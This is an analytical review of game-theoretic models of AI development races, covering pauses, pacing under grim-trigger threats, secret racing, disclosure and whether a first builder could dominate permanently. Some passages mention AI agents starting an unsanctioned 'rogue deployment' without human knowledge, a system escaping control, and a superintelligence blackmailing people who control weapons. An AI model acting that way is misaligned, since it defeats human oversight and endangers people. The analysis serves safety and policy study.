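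If the chance that the rival is rational is below 9%, both firms race for ever in every equilibrium. Between 9% and 17%, rational firms may either stop immediately or race for ever, depending on what they expect of each other. Above 17%, racing for ever is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm that expected the race to go on for ever would do better to stop first.

Two rational firms could still both fail to stop in the highest zone, but the probability falls quickly as trust rises. It is at most (b/a)², where a is the actual odds that a firm is rational and b is the odds at the 17% boundary. This limit is about 4% if each firm has a 50% chance of being rational, and less than 0.1% if the chance is 90%.

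The boundaries are low because racing forever is worth so little in this example that a firm loses hardly anything by stopping while the other races on. They show when a rational firm will stop, but the world may still be unsafe when it does. If each firm has a 50% chance of being rational, there is a 75% chance that at least one of the two never stops, in which case a disaster is certain.

### Why faster news can make things worse

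The boundaries move as news becomes faster. The figures below are the chance that the rival is rational.

| Average delay | Every equilibrium races for ever below | Racing for ever is not an equilibrium above |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 5% |

Suppose each firm gives the other a 10% chance of being rational. When the average delay is 2 units, they can stop together, because waiting for proof would expose them to the hazard for a long time. When the delay is 1 unit, waiting for proof is safer, so T rises and a 10% chance is no longer enough to keep a firm to the agreed time. Neither firm will stop first either, because news of the stop would still take too long to reach the other, so both wait indefinitely for evidence that the other has stopped.

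When the delay falls to half a unit, stopping becomes possible again, this time because a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to find out and follow before a disaster is likely. For firms with this level of trust, stopping is impossible when the average delay is between about 0.8 and 1.5 units and possible outside that range.

In the one-shot game, by contrast, better inspection always lowered the assurance threshold, because inspectors caught a rival that was racing and the cheated side could resume. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn that a rival has *stopped*, and a firm that stopped in vain cannot resume. Faster news therefore doesn't protect a firm from a rival that never stops, but it makes it safer to wait and see whether the rival stops.

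The reversal also happens only in a narrow range of trust. In this example, each firm must put the chance that its rival is rational between about 7% and 12%. Lowering the hazard from 1 to 0.55, just above the gain from scaling, moves the range to about 53% to 57%. In both cases, faster news outside the range either helps or makes no difference to whether the firms can stop. Fudenberg and Koh's result is a good reason not to assume that every improvement in monitoring helps, but it is a weak argument against monitoring itself.

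### If the danger outlasts development

The ceiling also depends on the hazard ending when development does. Assuming this is reasonable if the danger is that the next, more capable system will escape control, but less so if existing systems could still escape, or if someone could steal and misuse them.

Fudenberg and Koh consider a hazard that stays at its highest level after both firms have stopped. Stopping then prevents the danger from growing but doesn't remove it, so a firm compares the gain from scaling only with the *increase* in the hazard. The ceiling is now the point where the proportional gain is no greater than

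(rate of increase of the hazard) / (discount rate + hazard).

If the hazard is severe but constant, this expression is 0, and the danger gives the firms no reason to stop. In the worked example, where the hazard grows at a rate of 0.4, the expression is always below 0.4, which is less than the 0.8 gain from scaling when the firms are level. The ceiling of 3.5 therefore no longer applies, and the proof sets no limit on how far the firms scale.

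A higher hazard can even prolong such a race. Firms that already face a large, permanent danger expect to lose their profits soon anyway, so they lose less from a little more danger. In the original model, by contrast, increasing the hazard at every level of technology never raises the ceiling.

A smaller change is to let the hazard depend on how many firms are racing, so that one racer creates half as much danger as two. When one firm stops, the other is safer and has more reason to continue. Fudenberg and Koh show that the frontier still has an upper limit, set by the hazard from a single racer. In the worked example, the limit rises from 3.5 to 5.2.

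The model also leaves out any decisive victory. Profits change smoothly as technology improves, and the firm that is behind always earns some profit. If reaching a certain level allowed one firm to shut the other down, the gain from scaling could jump just before that level. A firm that would have stopped at the ceiling might then continue alone, and a rival that stopped first could no longer rely on the other to follow.

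A stop in this model is permanent, whereas most proposals for slowing AI development are for pauses that could end. If a firm can resume, stopping at the ceiling no longer guarantees that its rival will stop too. Fudenberg and Koh note that threats to resume could then sustain a race beyond the ceiling, but could also support an agreement to stop well before it.

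## Races in which players can slow down and resume

A firm that can resume development can threaten to do so, and this threat can sustain a slowdown. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) drop their earlier assumption that stopping is final. They respond to Amodei's call, made the same month, to slow AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. They ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

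### Speed, safety and danger

At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the fastest possible). Its capability is the sum of its past progress, so a pause leaves it unchanged. Each firm always sees the other's capability.

Meanwhile, a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. It represents the most capable system people can handle safely, given the state of alignment research and AI institutions. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, there is a hazard of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits, and this hazard may grow with the distance from the threshold. The danger continues during a pause until the threshold catches up with the more capable firm, whereas in the earlier model it ended when the firms stopped.

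*Racing* means developing at speed 1 forever. *Pacing* means moving along the threshold at speed g, so that the technology keeps improving and the disaster never happens.

A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's rises, with α greater than β. Profits therefore grow at α − β if both firms race, but at only g(α − β) if both pace.

The hazard usually changes during a race, as the firms move further from safety. The *effective hazard* is the constant hazard that would give a race starting at the threshold the same value as it has under the actual hazard. If the actual hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, the effective hazard equals it.

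With a discount rate r and an effective hazard h, the future profits of two equally capable firms at the threshold are worth the following, per unit of current profit:

Both pace: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

Both race: 1 / (r − (α − β) + h)

### Three ranges of danger

The main theorem concerns *Markov perfect equilibria*, in which each firm's speed depends only on the current positions of the two firms and the safety threshold. Whatever those positions are, neither firm could gain by changing its own plan.

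| Effective hazard | Racing | Pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | equilibrium | not an equilibrium |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| Above (1 − g)α | not an equilibrium | equilibrium |

In one of the paper's examples, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2, so the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard, 0.9, is between them. Pacing is worth 1/2.5 = 0.400 and racing 1/2.9 ≈ 0.345. Both firms prefer pacing, but either outcome can last.

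The lower cut-off comes from the payoff a firm can guarantee itself by racing, whatever its rival does. Its rival cannot go faster, so the racing firm always has the most capable system. The danger is therefore the same as if both raced, and the firm's profits are at least as high. If the effective hazard were 0.4, racing would be worth at least 1/2.4, or 0.417, more than the 0.400 from pacing. Both firms would prefer the race, as in a deadlock.

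At the upper cut-off, the firm that might deviate is ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to speed g at the threshold, it gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α and escapes the hazard for as long as it stays ahead. The rival's progress is the same either way. The leader therefore gains from slowing only if the effective hazard is above (1 − g)α.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a leader that is at the threshold and 0.1 ahead of its rival. If the leader races, it gets 0.345 per unit of its current profit. If it slows to speed g, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. Slowing is worth only 0.340 if the rival then keeps racing and the leader starts racing too, but 0.370 if both pace from then on.

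The gap between the cut-offs is (1 − g)β, which is the profit growth a firm gains when its *rival* slows down. A firm that slows down alone bears the cost of doing so without this gain.

The experimental game of Fernández Domingos and Han has three similar ranges if players must choose to be always safe or always unsafe. Unsafe development is the only equilibrium when the maximum risk of a setback is below about 51%. Both choices are equilibria between about 51% and 92%, and above that only safe development is. Players in that game risk only their own progress, so the pattern doesn't require a shared disaster.

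### The threat of a renewed race

Suppose instead that each firm had to choose speed g or speed 1 at the start and keep it forever. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other values as before, the payoffs would be as follows.

| Outcome for a firm | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both pace (R) | 0.400 |
| It races, the rival paces (T) | 0.417 |
| Both race (P) | 0.345 |
| It paces, the rival races (S) | 0.256 |

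This is a prisoner's dilemma. But if firms can change speed and see each other do so, then when one starts to race, its rival immediately does too. The firm that started gets 0.345 instead of 0.417, so it prefers to keep pacing. The condition for restraint changes from R ≥ T to R ≥ P, which is much easier to satisfy.

Fudenberg and Koh prove a version of this for a wide range of profit functions, as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cut-off. The firms follow a *grim trigger* rule, in which both pace until one departs from the threshold, and then both race forever. This rule sustains permanent pacing if and only if each firm prefers pacing to a joint race at every level of capability they will pass through.

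The threat to race forever is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that will race forever. No harsher threat is possible, since a firm can always guarantee itself at least the value of a joint race by racing.

Still, carrying out the threat to race would badly hurt both firms. At a hazard of 0.9, a race has a 59% chance of ending in disaster within one unit of time, and disaster is certain in the long run. After one firm departs from pacing, both would therefore rather return to it than race, and a firm that expects to be forgiven has less to fear from departing.

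The Markov equilibrium avoids this weakness because the firms can return to pacing. The firm that is behind races until it catches up, the leader waits if waiting is worthwhile, and then both pace. A firm that sprints a little way ahead gains only a temporary lead.

### Starting too far ahead

Whether this equilibrium leads to pacing depends on where the firms start. If they are level but already above the threshold, with a constant hazard of 0.9, they will pause only if safety can catch up within about 0.12 units of time, a wait that carries an 11% chance of disaster. If the wait would be longer, both prefer to keep racing, even though disaster is then certain eventually. A call to slow down that came too late would therefore fail even if the firms trusted each other completely.

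A large lead can also prevent pacing. The follower keeps racing until it draws level, so a leader that slows down loses its whole lead. In the example, a leader at the threshold waits for its rival only if its lead is below about 0.29. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a larger lead instead made the leader more willing to pause, because it could pause and still probably win.

Real followers may not be able to do that. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. Followers can train on a leader's outputs, copy its proven methods and read its published research. The article concludes that limits on American developers' computing power or methods would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

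Drafting makes restraint easier in the model. If the follower could never go faster than the leader, a leader that slowed to speed g would keep its lead and get the full 0.400 without any agreement. Chinese developers do not depend on American ones to that extent, but even partial dependence reduces what a leader loses by slowing first.

Above the upper cut-off, a leader at the threshold slows down however large its lead is. When two firms are level, neither can reduce the danger by slowing while the other races. But Fudenberg and Koh point out that a firm can pause and let its rival pull ahead. The rival then controls the danger to both firms, and it has a reason to wait for safety because a disaster would end its own profits too. They use this argument to put an upper limit on the probability of disaster by any given date, even when firms can base their choices on everything that has happened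 so far. The proof requires safety to advance at more than half the speed of a race, and r to be greater than α.

### Faster safety and more patient firms

Both cut-offs fall as g rises, because pacing firms then give up less growth. With a constant hazard of 0.9, only racing is an equilibrium when g is below 0.1. Racing and pacing are both equilibria when g is between 0.1 and 0.55, and racing is no longer an equilibrium when g is above 0.55.

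If the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, since the racers move away from safety more slowly. This encourages racing, while the smaller growth advantage discourages it. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the second effect is at least as strong as the first, provided that the hazard does not rise more and more steeply with distance.

Faster safety research may not be enough to rule out a race. Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to distance. If it rises by 4 or less per unit of distance, racing remains an equilibrium for every g below 1, given the example's values for α, β and r.

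Patience helps for a different reason. A patient firm gives more weight to the later part of a race, when the firms are further from safety. In the paper's example, the hazard rises by about 6.4 per unit of distance. Lowering the discount rate from 3 to 1.5 raises the effective hazard from 0.9 to 1.26, which is above the upper cut-off, so racing is no longer an equilibrium. If the hazard is constant, the later part of a race is no more dangerous than the beginning, so patience does not affect the cut-offs.

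### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI companies often have stronger models in-house than any they have released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it. Until deployment, the model earns nothing, creates no danger and is invisible to the rival.

A firm can now race in secret while its rival paces. By the time the rival sees the first result and starts racing, the firm has a lead of (1 − g) times the lag. It keeps this lead permanently, because nobody can catch a firm moving at full speed.

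With a constant hazard of 0.9, the value of racing in secret rises from 0.345 with no lag towards 0.417 as the lag grows. It reaches 0.400, the value of pacing, at a lag of about 0.61, so pacing is an equilibrium only up to that lag. This limit depends heavily on the hazard.

| Constant hazard | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 1.50 |

Pacing is an equilibrium at every lag when the hazard is 1 or more, and at no lag when the hazard is below 0.5. Racing together is also an equilibrium at every lag and hazard in this version, which only requires that neither firm gain by changing its plan at the start.

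These lags depend on the assumed discount rate and the shape of the hazard, so they are not forecasts. If one unit of time were a year, 0.61 would be about seven months, but a discount rate of 3 would mean that a firm valued a dollar of profit a year from now at five cents. With a discount rate of 1.5, the longest lag at a hazard of 0.9 would be 1.41. If the hazard keeps rising with distance, as in the paper's example, racing against a rival that never responded would be worth just under 0.400, so secrecy would not be worthwhile at any lag.

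Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through evaluators who work inside the company. METR, an independent evaluator, gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first report on such risks, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). The risk report covered February and March and came out on May 19, so a rival relying on it would have learned of a March sprint about two months later.

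More frequent disclosure would help. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power between uses such as serving customers and developing new capabilities, and that an independent auditor check the figures. This would reveal a company's speed as well as its results, so a rival could notice a sprint before it produced a model.

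Delaying releases would have the opposite effect. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk endorsed Amodei's call but added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. In the model, withholding them lengthens the lag and makes secret racing more attractive. A delay also gives followers less to copy, as ChinaTalk points out. It could therefore protect a leader from its followers while weakening trust among the leaders.

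The assumption that undeployed models are harmless is doubtful. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. If the danger begins as soon as a firm develops a model, a secret racer faces the hazard before it earns anything from its lead. In the example with a constant hazard of 0.9, secretly racing forever would then be worth less than pacing, whatever the lag.

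### What pacing depends on

As in the earlier model, firms lose only their own profits in a disaster. At a constant hazard of 0.4 they race, even though a disaster has a 33% chance of happening in the first unit of time and would also harm everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted some of the harm to society. If a firm considered a disaster ten times as bad as losing its future profits, the lower cut-off would fall from a hazard of 0.5 to 0.05.

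Firms that care only about profit may also cooperate by taking turns, with one racing while the other waits, which is worse than pacing. Both firms can gain from this if α is greater than the sum of the discount rate and a constant hazard in the middle range. With r = 1.2, a hazard of 0.6 and the other values as before, pacing is worth 1.43 to each firm, and taking turns can be worth more than 5. The threat of a renewed race enforces turn-taking just as well as it enforces pacing.

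The safety threshold rises by itself in this model, but much actual safety research happens inside the firms, where it competes with speed for resources, as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. If racing firms took resources away from safety work, the threshold would rise more slowly during a race, which could only make racing less attractive. Pacing would be harder to sustain if safety researchers needed new frontier models to study, because a slower frontier would then slow safety research too. The example can absorb some of this slowing, since at a constant hazard of 0.9 pacing remains an equilibrium until g falls from 0.5 to below 0.1.

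In the model, the hazard also depends only on how far ahead of safety the leading firm is. Amodei argues in the November essay that the hazard depends heavily on how carefully developers train and test their systems, and on whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong. Two firms with equal capabilities could then pose very different dangers, and firms would need to watch more than each other's speed.

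Both firms also know exactly where the threshold is. If they disagreed about how far safety research had advanced, the more optimistic firm could think it was pacing while its rival saw it as racing. Under a grim trigger, this honest disagreement would start a permanent race.

Adding firms does not necessarily make pacing harder. If each extra rival reduces a firm's profits as much as the first one does, racing together becomes less profitable as firms are added. In the example, three firms racing together would have no profit growth, so any danger would make them prefer pacing. The firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model race at an expected loss when there are enough of them, but they cannot punish a competitor that speeds up. Firms using a grim trigger can, as long as every firm sees every departure from pacing and would respond to it.

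Finally, no firm ever wins for good, so the one that is behind can always race in response. The economist Jason Furman describes the AI industry similarly in Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), saying that the race has no finish line and that customers can switch between AI products fairly easily. But he makes an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where the second-best system may be useless. If a lead there let one side win permanently, that side would have no reason to fear a renewed race.

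## An agent that could win every later game

The threat of a renewed race protects a stop only if the side that was cheated can still race when it finds out.

### Punishment in later rounds

Suppose the same two sides play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Let δ be the weight each side gives to the next round compared with the current one, so that δ is close to 1 for a patient side and close to 0 for one that cares only about the current round. Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971) analyses how players can sustain cooperation by threatening to return to the one-shot equilibrium. In the race game, this threat is a grim trigger, under which both sides race in every round after the first breach.

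A side that keeps stopping gets R in every round. A side that breaks the stop gets T once and P from then on, which averages (1 − δ)T + δP per round. Stopping is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With p at 5%, T is 5 and P is −4.5, so δ must be at least 5/9.5, or about 0.53. If δ is 0.8, the later rounds together weigh four times as much as the first, so a player who cheats gains 5 and then loses 18. If δ is 0.4, they weigh only two-thirds as much, so the player gains 5, loses 3 and comes out ahead.

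This calculation treats W, L and D as the gains and losses of a single round, so it assumes that both sides can survive a disaster and go on playing. That assumption is reasonable for successive generations of an ordinary weapon, but not for a technology that might kill everyone.

### When the first success is final

The next model is only illustrative. It is the same as the last one, except that the outcome of the first race, either a safe win for one side or doom for both, repeats in every later round.

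A side that races alone now expects T in the first round and T again in every later one, because its rival can no longer change the result. If both sides keep stopping, each gets R in every round. The combined weight of all rounds is 1/(1 − δ), so stopping is an equilibrium when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T/(1 − δ).

The factor 1/(1 − δ) cancels, leaving the one-shot condition R ≥ T. In the running example that means p ≥ 10%, however patient the sides are. At p = 5%, a lone racer expects a total of 50 if δ is 0.9 and 500 if δ is 0.99. Greater patience increases the prize and the catastrophe by the same factor, and nobody is left to punish the winner.

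In reality a victory might or might not last. Let m be the chance that the first result is final, and suppose that otherwise the rival recovers and races in every later round. The condition becomes

δ(1 − m) ≥ (T − R) / (T − P),

so a chance of finality has the same effect as impatience. At p = 5%, even perfectly patient sides can keep a stop only if m is below about 47%.

The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) makes the argument informally. It argues that overfishing and climate change become easier to solve as countries deal with each other repeatedly and see the damage, whereas with AGI these pressures are absent or too slow, leaving "a permanent Prisoner's Dilemma". The model supports the point about repetition. But a final prize only removes repetition as one remedy for a prisoner's dilemma and doesn't create the dilemma, which still requires p to be below 10%.

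### Punishment before anyone has won

A superintelligence takes time to build, and a rival that notices the attempt can start racing before it succeeds. Let h be the chance that the cheat finishes first despite this response. The other assumptions of the basic model stay in place, so only the winner's system matters for survival. The cheat expects

(1 − p)(hW + (1 − h)L) + pD.

At p = 5%, this payoff is 5 if the cheat is certain to finish first and −4.5 if the rival catches up completely and the race is even. Each percentage point of h adds 0.19, so the payoff reaches 0 when h is about 74%. If a head start gives the cheat no more than that chance of winning, stopping is an equilibrium again, even though the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma at this level of risk.

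The rival's response also has to be credible. Once the cheat is racing, the rival's best reply is to join in, because it is otherwise certain to lose, and joining gives it at least a 26% chance of winning and adds no danger. If the loser's system could also cause doom, the rival would be more reluctant to respond, and would let the cheat go ahead once h passed 79%. Below that level, a second dangerous system makes cheating unattractive, so the limit on h rises from 74% to 79%.

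Suppose that the rival catches up completely with probability d and otherwise not at all. The cheat then gets P with probability d and T otherwise, so stopping is an equilibrium when d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), which is again 0.53. This condition has the same form as in repeated play, with d, the chance of a response in time, in place of δ.

| Probability of doom (p) | Highest safe h if losing is worth −10 | Highest safe h if losing is worth −50 |
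|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 85% |
| 2% | 59% | 86% |
| 5% | 74% | 91% |
| 8% | 89% | 96% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% |

A greater fear of losing makes this stop *more* stable, because a side that starts a race here may lose it. In the one-shot game, L had no effect on T.

The longer the work takes, the more time the rival has to notice and respond. If a lone builder is equally likely to succeed at any moment and needs two years on average, a rival that can match its speed has about 15 months. If the average is two months, the rival has less than six weeks.

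A side also needs the means to race in order to respond to a breakout, and it would lack them if it had dismantled its laboratories and chip factories. At p = 5%, a stop would therefore be more stable if both sides could reverse it than if only the cheat could. Above 10%, both sides could safely give up those means, since neither would gain by racing alone.

A quick response doesn't remove the need for trust either. If h is 60%, a side that cheats expects −2.6 and the other side expects −6.4, compared with −4.5 each if they start together. This is a stag hunt, and each side needs to be at least 42% confident that the other will stop.

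A rival could try to wreck the project instead of racing in response. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this kind of deterrence regime Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. States would threaten sabotage, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, missile strikes against any attempt to build superintelligence. The threat takes effect before there is a winner, as it must. But if a wrecked project only puts the cheat back where it started, the cheat loses nothing by trying. With p at 5%, an attempt with a one in ten chance of escaping sabotage is still worth 0.5. A failed attempt must therefore also leave the cheat worse off than before, by at least 5 if sabotage works half the time and by at least about 0.6 if it works nine times in ten.

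### The breakout argument

Aschenbrenner's 2024 claim that arms control would be extremely unstable depends on three assumptions. The first success must be final, or close to it. A breakout must be too fast for the rival to respond. And the side that breaks out must believe that its risk of doom is below p*, which is 10% in the running example.

If all three assumptions hold, he is right that a treaty with no other penalties would collapse, because each side would gain by cheating even if it were sure the other would comply. The assumption about speed is plausible because of the possibility of an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors. This could shorten the last stage of the work to less time than inspectors need to raise the alarm and governments need to act.

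The same speed weakens the assumption about risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that an intelligence explosion makes loss of control more likely because development is faster and less cautious. If hurrying raised p from 5% to 12%, a lone racer's expected payoff would be −2, so it would not want to break out even with no opponent. A side could still race out of fear, but that is the assurance problem, which better information can solve.

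Aschenbrenner also wrote that "the free world's very survival" would be at stake in the race, a passage quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. If losing is that bad, a breakout that might fail is a worse gamble, as the right-hand column of the table above indicates. So the argument depends heavily on a breakout being nearly certain to succeed.

### Promises that a winner could break

The leader might try to calm its rival by promising to be gentle after winning. Scholars of war call the difficulty with such promises a *commitment problem*. The political scientist James Fearon described three kinds in 1995, and Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traced all three to one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power.

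In an example with invented numbers, two states, A and B, share an income of 100 a year. A would have an 80% chance of winning a war this year, but from next year on B would have that chance. A war permanently destroys a tenth of the income, and the winner takes the rest forever. Both states value each year's income at 90% of the same income a year earlier, so the whole stream is worth 1,000.

If A fights now, it expects 80% of 900, or 720. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most 100 this year. From next year B could secure an average of 72 a year by fighting, so it will leave A no more than 28 a year, which makes those later years worth at most 252 to A. Peace therefore gives A at most 352, so A fights. B expects only 180 from the war and would rather have kept the peace and let A have 720. Both would prefer such a deal to war, but most of A's share would have to come in later years, when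 B no longer has a reason to give it.

In Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, both states want the rising state to guarantee its good behaviour, but both know that the guarantee will be worthless once that state is dominant. A permanent winner is the extreme case because the shift in power is total and irreversible. Suppose the laggard in the running example expects its rival to win, with p at 5%, so its expected payoff from waiting is −14. Attacking and ending the rival's project would give it −12. The leader could promise to share enough of its gains to raise L from −10 to −4. That would raise the laggard's payoff from waiting to −8.3 and prevent the attack, but only if the laggard believed the promise.

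Powell finds the same mechanism in bargaining over things that affect future bargaining power, such as the Golan Heights during the Six-Day War of 1967. A treaty on AI would be a bargain of this sort, because a side that accepted a smaller share of the world's computing power would also be less able to defend that share.

Stafford and Trager look for a bargain that avoids the problem. In their model, two states accumulate knowledge of AI, and one starts ahead. Knowledge brings a steady benefit, but research sometimes causes accidents that harm both states. At some unknown level of knowledge, a state reaches "transformative AI". From then on, that state benefits, the other is harmed, and neither can make another move.

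All punishment must therefore come earlier. Under the pact, the laggard does no research, and each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, which keeps the gap constant. If the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard resumes research, both go back to racing. Uncertainty about where the threshold lies helps sustain the pact, because a leader that knew its next discovery would be the last would have less reason to keep sharing discoveries in return for the laggard's restraint.

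In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the pact holds only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the laggard would rather try to overtake. With a gap of three or more, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it stops sharing. Lowering the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 makes the pact fail at every gap, because the leader no longer fears a race enough to share anything. As in the head-start model, a larger penalty for losing can make restraint easier.

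Paying a laggard not to race can fail where sharing knowledge succeeds, because shared knowledge keeps the laggard able to race. While the leader pays and the laggard does no research, the gap between them grows until the laggard can no longer credibly threaten to resume, and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this resumes before the gap gets that wide. The leader foresees that too and stops paying even sooner, so the deal can unravel from the start.

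But the pact still allows a permanent winner. The leader keeps its final discovery to itself and reaches transformative AI first, and the laggard accepts this in return for years of useful technology and fewer accidents. The laggard would need a much better offer if it expected the winner to destroy it.

Root is more pessimistic about repetition. In the simplest version of Root's RAND model of the United States and China, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other. Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that arrive with a breakthrough, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. In a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs never change, repetition alone cannot make players worse off than P, because either can guarantee itself at least P by racing in every round. Repetition can do harm only if something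 carries over between rounds, such as a lead that an early winner can build on.

### What it takes to win every game

This report has so far assumed a permanent winner. Intelligence alone could not make an agent win every game, because many games limit what skill can achieve. In noughts and crosses, a careful child can draw against any opponent. Computer scientists proved in 2007 that checkers is also a draw if both sides play perfectly. Perfect play in chess also leads to a fixed result, although nobody knows what it is, and no intelligence could do better than that against a perfect opponent. Chess programs beat every human because humans play far from perfectly.

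Chance can protect a weaker player as well. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon imagines a general who chooses where to attack by tossing coins in a private room. A superintelligence could not predict the direction before the order went out, however well it reasoned, because it would lack the information.

To win regardless of how well its rival plays, an agent needs a better position as well as more skill. It might have more resources, like a chess player whose opponent starts without a queen. It might be faster and make several moves for each of its rival's. Or it might know more, perhaps by reading the rival's messages. A superintelligence could use its skill to gain all of these advantages, but the rival can still act while it is doing so.

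In games that aren't purely competitive, it is less clear what winning means. The economist Mehmet Ismail tries to define it in *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (Ismail, 2022), and argues that four assumptions about a human and a machine cannot all be true:

- The machine is superhuman. It outscores the human in some game, the human never outscores it in any game, and it is able to score at least as well as people do on average.
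- The human can see the machine's strategy.
- The human is rational and chooses the best reply to that strategy.
- The machine cannot perfectly predict what the human will do.

The proof uses the *centipede game*, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or continue. The total grows with every turn, but whoever stops gets the larger share. In a version with six turns, stopping at once gives the first player 2 and the second 1. If the first continues and the second stops, they get 1 and 4. If nobody ever stops, they get 8 and 7. A perfectly rational pair, reasoning backwards from the last turn, would stop immediately. People in experiments usually continue for a while and earn more.

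To match them, the machine has to continue too. A human who can see where the machine plans to stop will stop one turn earlier, get the larger share and outscore the machine, which contradicts the first assumption. Ismail adds that any three of the assumptions are compatible. He recommends restricting machines' access to certain data about people and giving selected researchers access to the machines' strategies.

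The argument works against a machine with a fixed plan but can fail against one that randomises. Suppose the human knows the machine's probabilities but not which action it will draw. When the machine moves second, it continues until the last turn of the game and stops there with 60% probability. The human's best reply is never to stop, which gives the human 6.2 and the machine 7.6. When the machine moves first, it continues until its own last turn and stops there with 60% probability. The human's best reply is to continue until the last turn of the game, which gives the human 6.2 and the machine 5.6. Over the two games, the machine leads by 13.2 to 12.4. The human could outscore the machine by stopping at the first opportunity in each game, but a rational player would not do so because the human's total would then be only 6.

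Even without this gap, the theorem would have little bearing on permanent winners. A permanent winner needs enough control to decide which games its rival can play, but it need not outscore the rival in every game someone might propose. An agent with that much control would also be unlikely to let its rival read its plans.

### Whether the first builder would dominate

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that finishing first would bring a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough power for complete world domination. Very advanced AI might well overwhelm a rival that had only today's systems, but each new level of AI would not necessarily overwhelm the level just below it. The winner might need to be many levels ahead, and several things could prevent such a large lead.

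The leader in a race to build superintelligence might not get far enough ahead to win every later game. Imitation may be easier than invention, and followers could steal the leader's work. On a five-level scale of security, the companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, while only the top level would keep out the most determined state. A follower could also resort to sabotage or military attack. Military strength may also depend on producing drones and other weapons in large numbers, which takes factories as well as ideas. An intelligence explosion might still create a large lead, but it would also make the builder more likely to lose control of the system, and the system would then be the permanent winner.

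These doubts lead Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum to lower T in their payoff table from 4 to 3. R is also 3, so racing is no longer a dominant strategy. They warn that only the order of their numbers matters, but this small change affects that order. If T were 3.1, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, and at 2.9 it would be a stag hunt. Their reasons for lowering T are good, but they don't determine how far to lower it.

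Fearon's case against a permanent winner rests on nuclear weapons. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. To overcome a nuclear-armed rival, a state with AGI would have to destroy all the rival's weapons in one strike or build an almost perfect defence. Fearon thinks both unlikely, even with superintelligence.

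A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions, so even a superintelligence would struggle to estimate its chance of success. The defender could add decoys and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If the attacker had a perfect missile shield, the defender could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities or hide them on the seabed. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences.

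If a winner could neither invade its rival nor safely bomb the rival's laboratories, the prize would be smaller and less permanent. In the running example, lowering W from 10 to 4 reduces p* from 10% to 4.3%. At p = 5%, a lone racer's expected payoff would then be −0.7, and the game would be a stag hunt. Nuclear weapons also give the loser a way to punish the winner after the race, so m would fall and patience would matter again.

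Much of this reasoning assumes that the defender has time to adapt. Hiding more submarines or rebuilding a command network takes years, so a superintelligence that arrived suddenly would face the forces already in place. Fearon also grants that his argument fails if an AI could manipulate or blackmail the people who control the weapons. He regards this as close to mind control, but manipulating or blackmailing a few well-chosen people might be enough. And even if the winner could not conquer its rival, it might still become far richer and more influential, which some governments would value almost as much as conquest.

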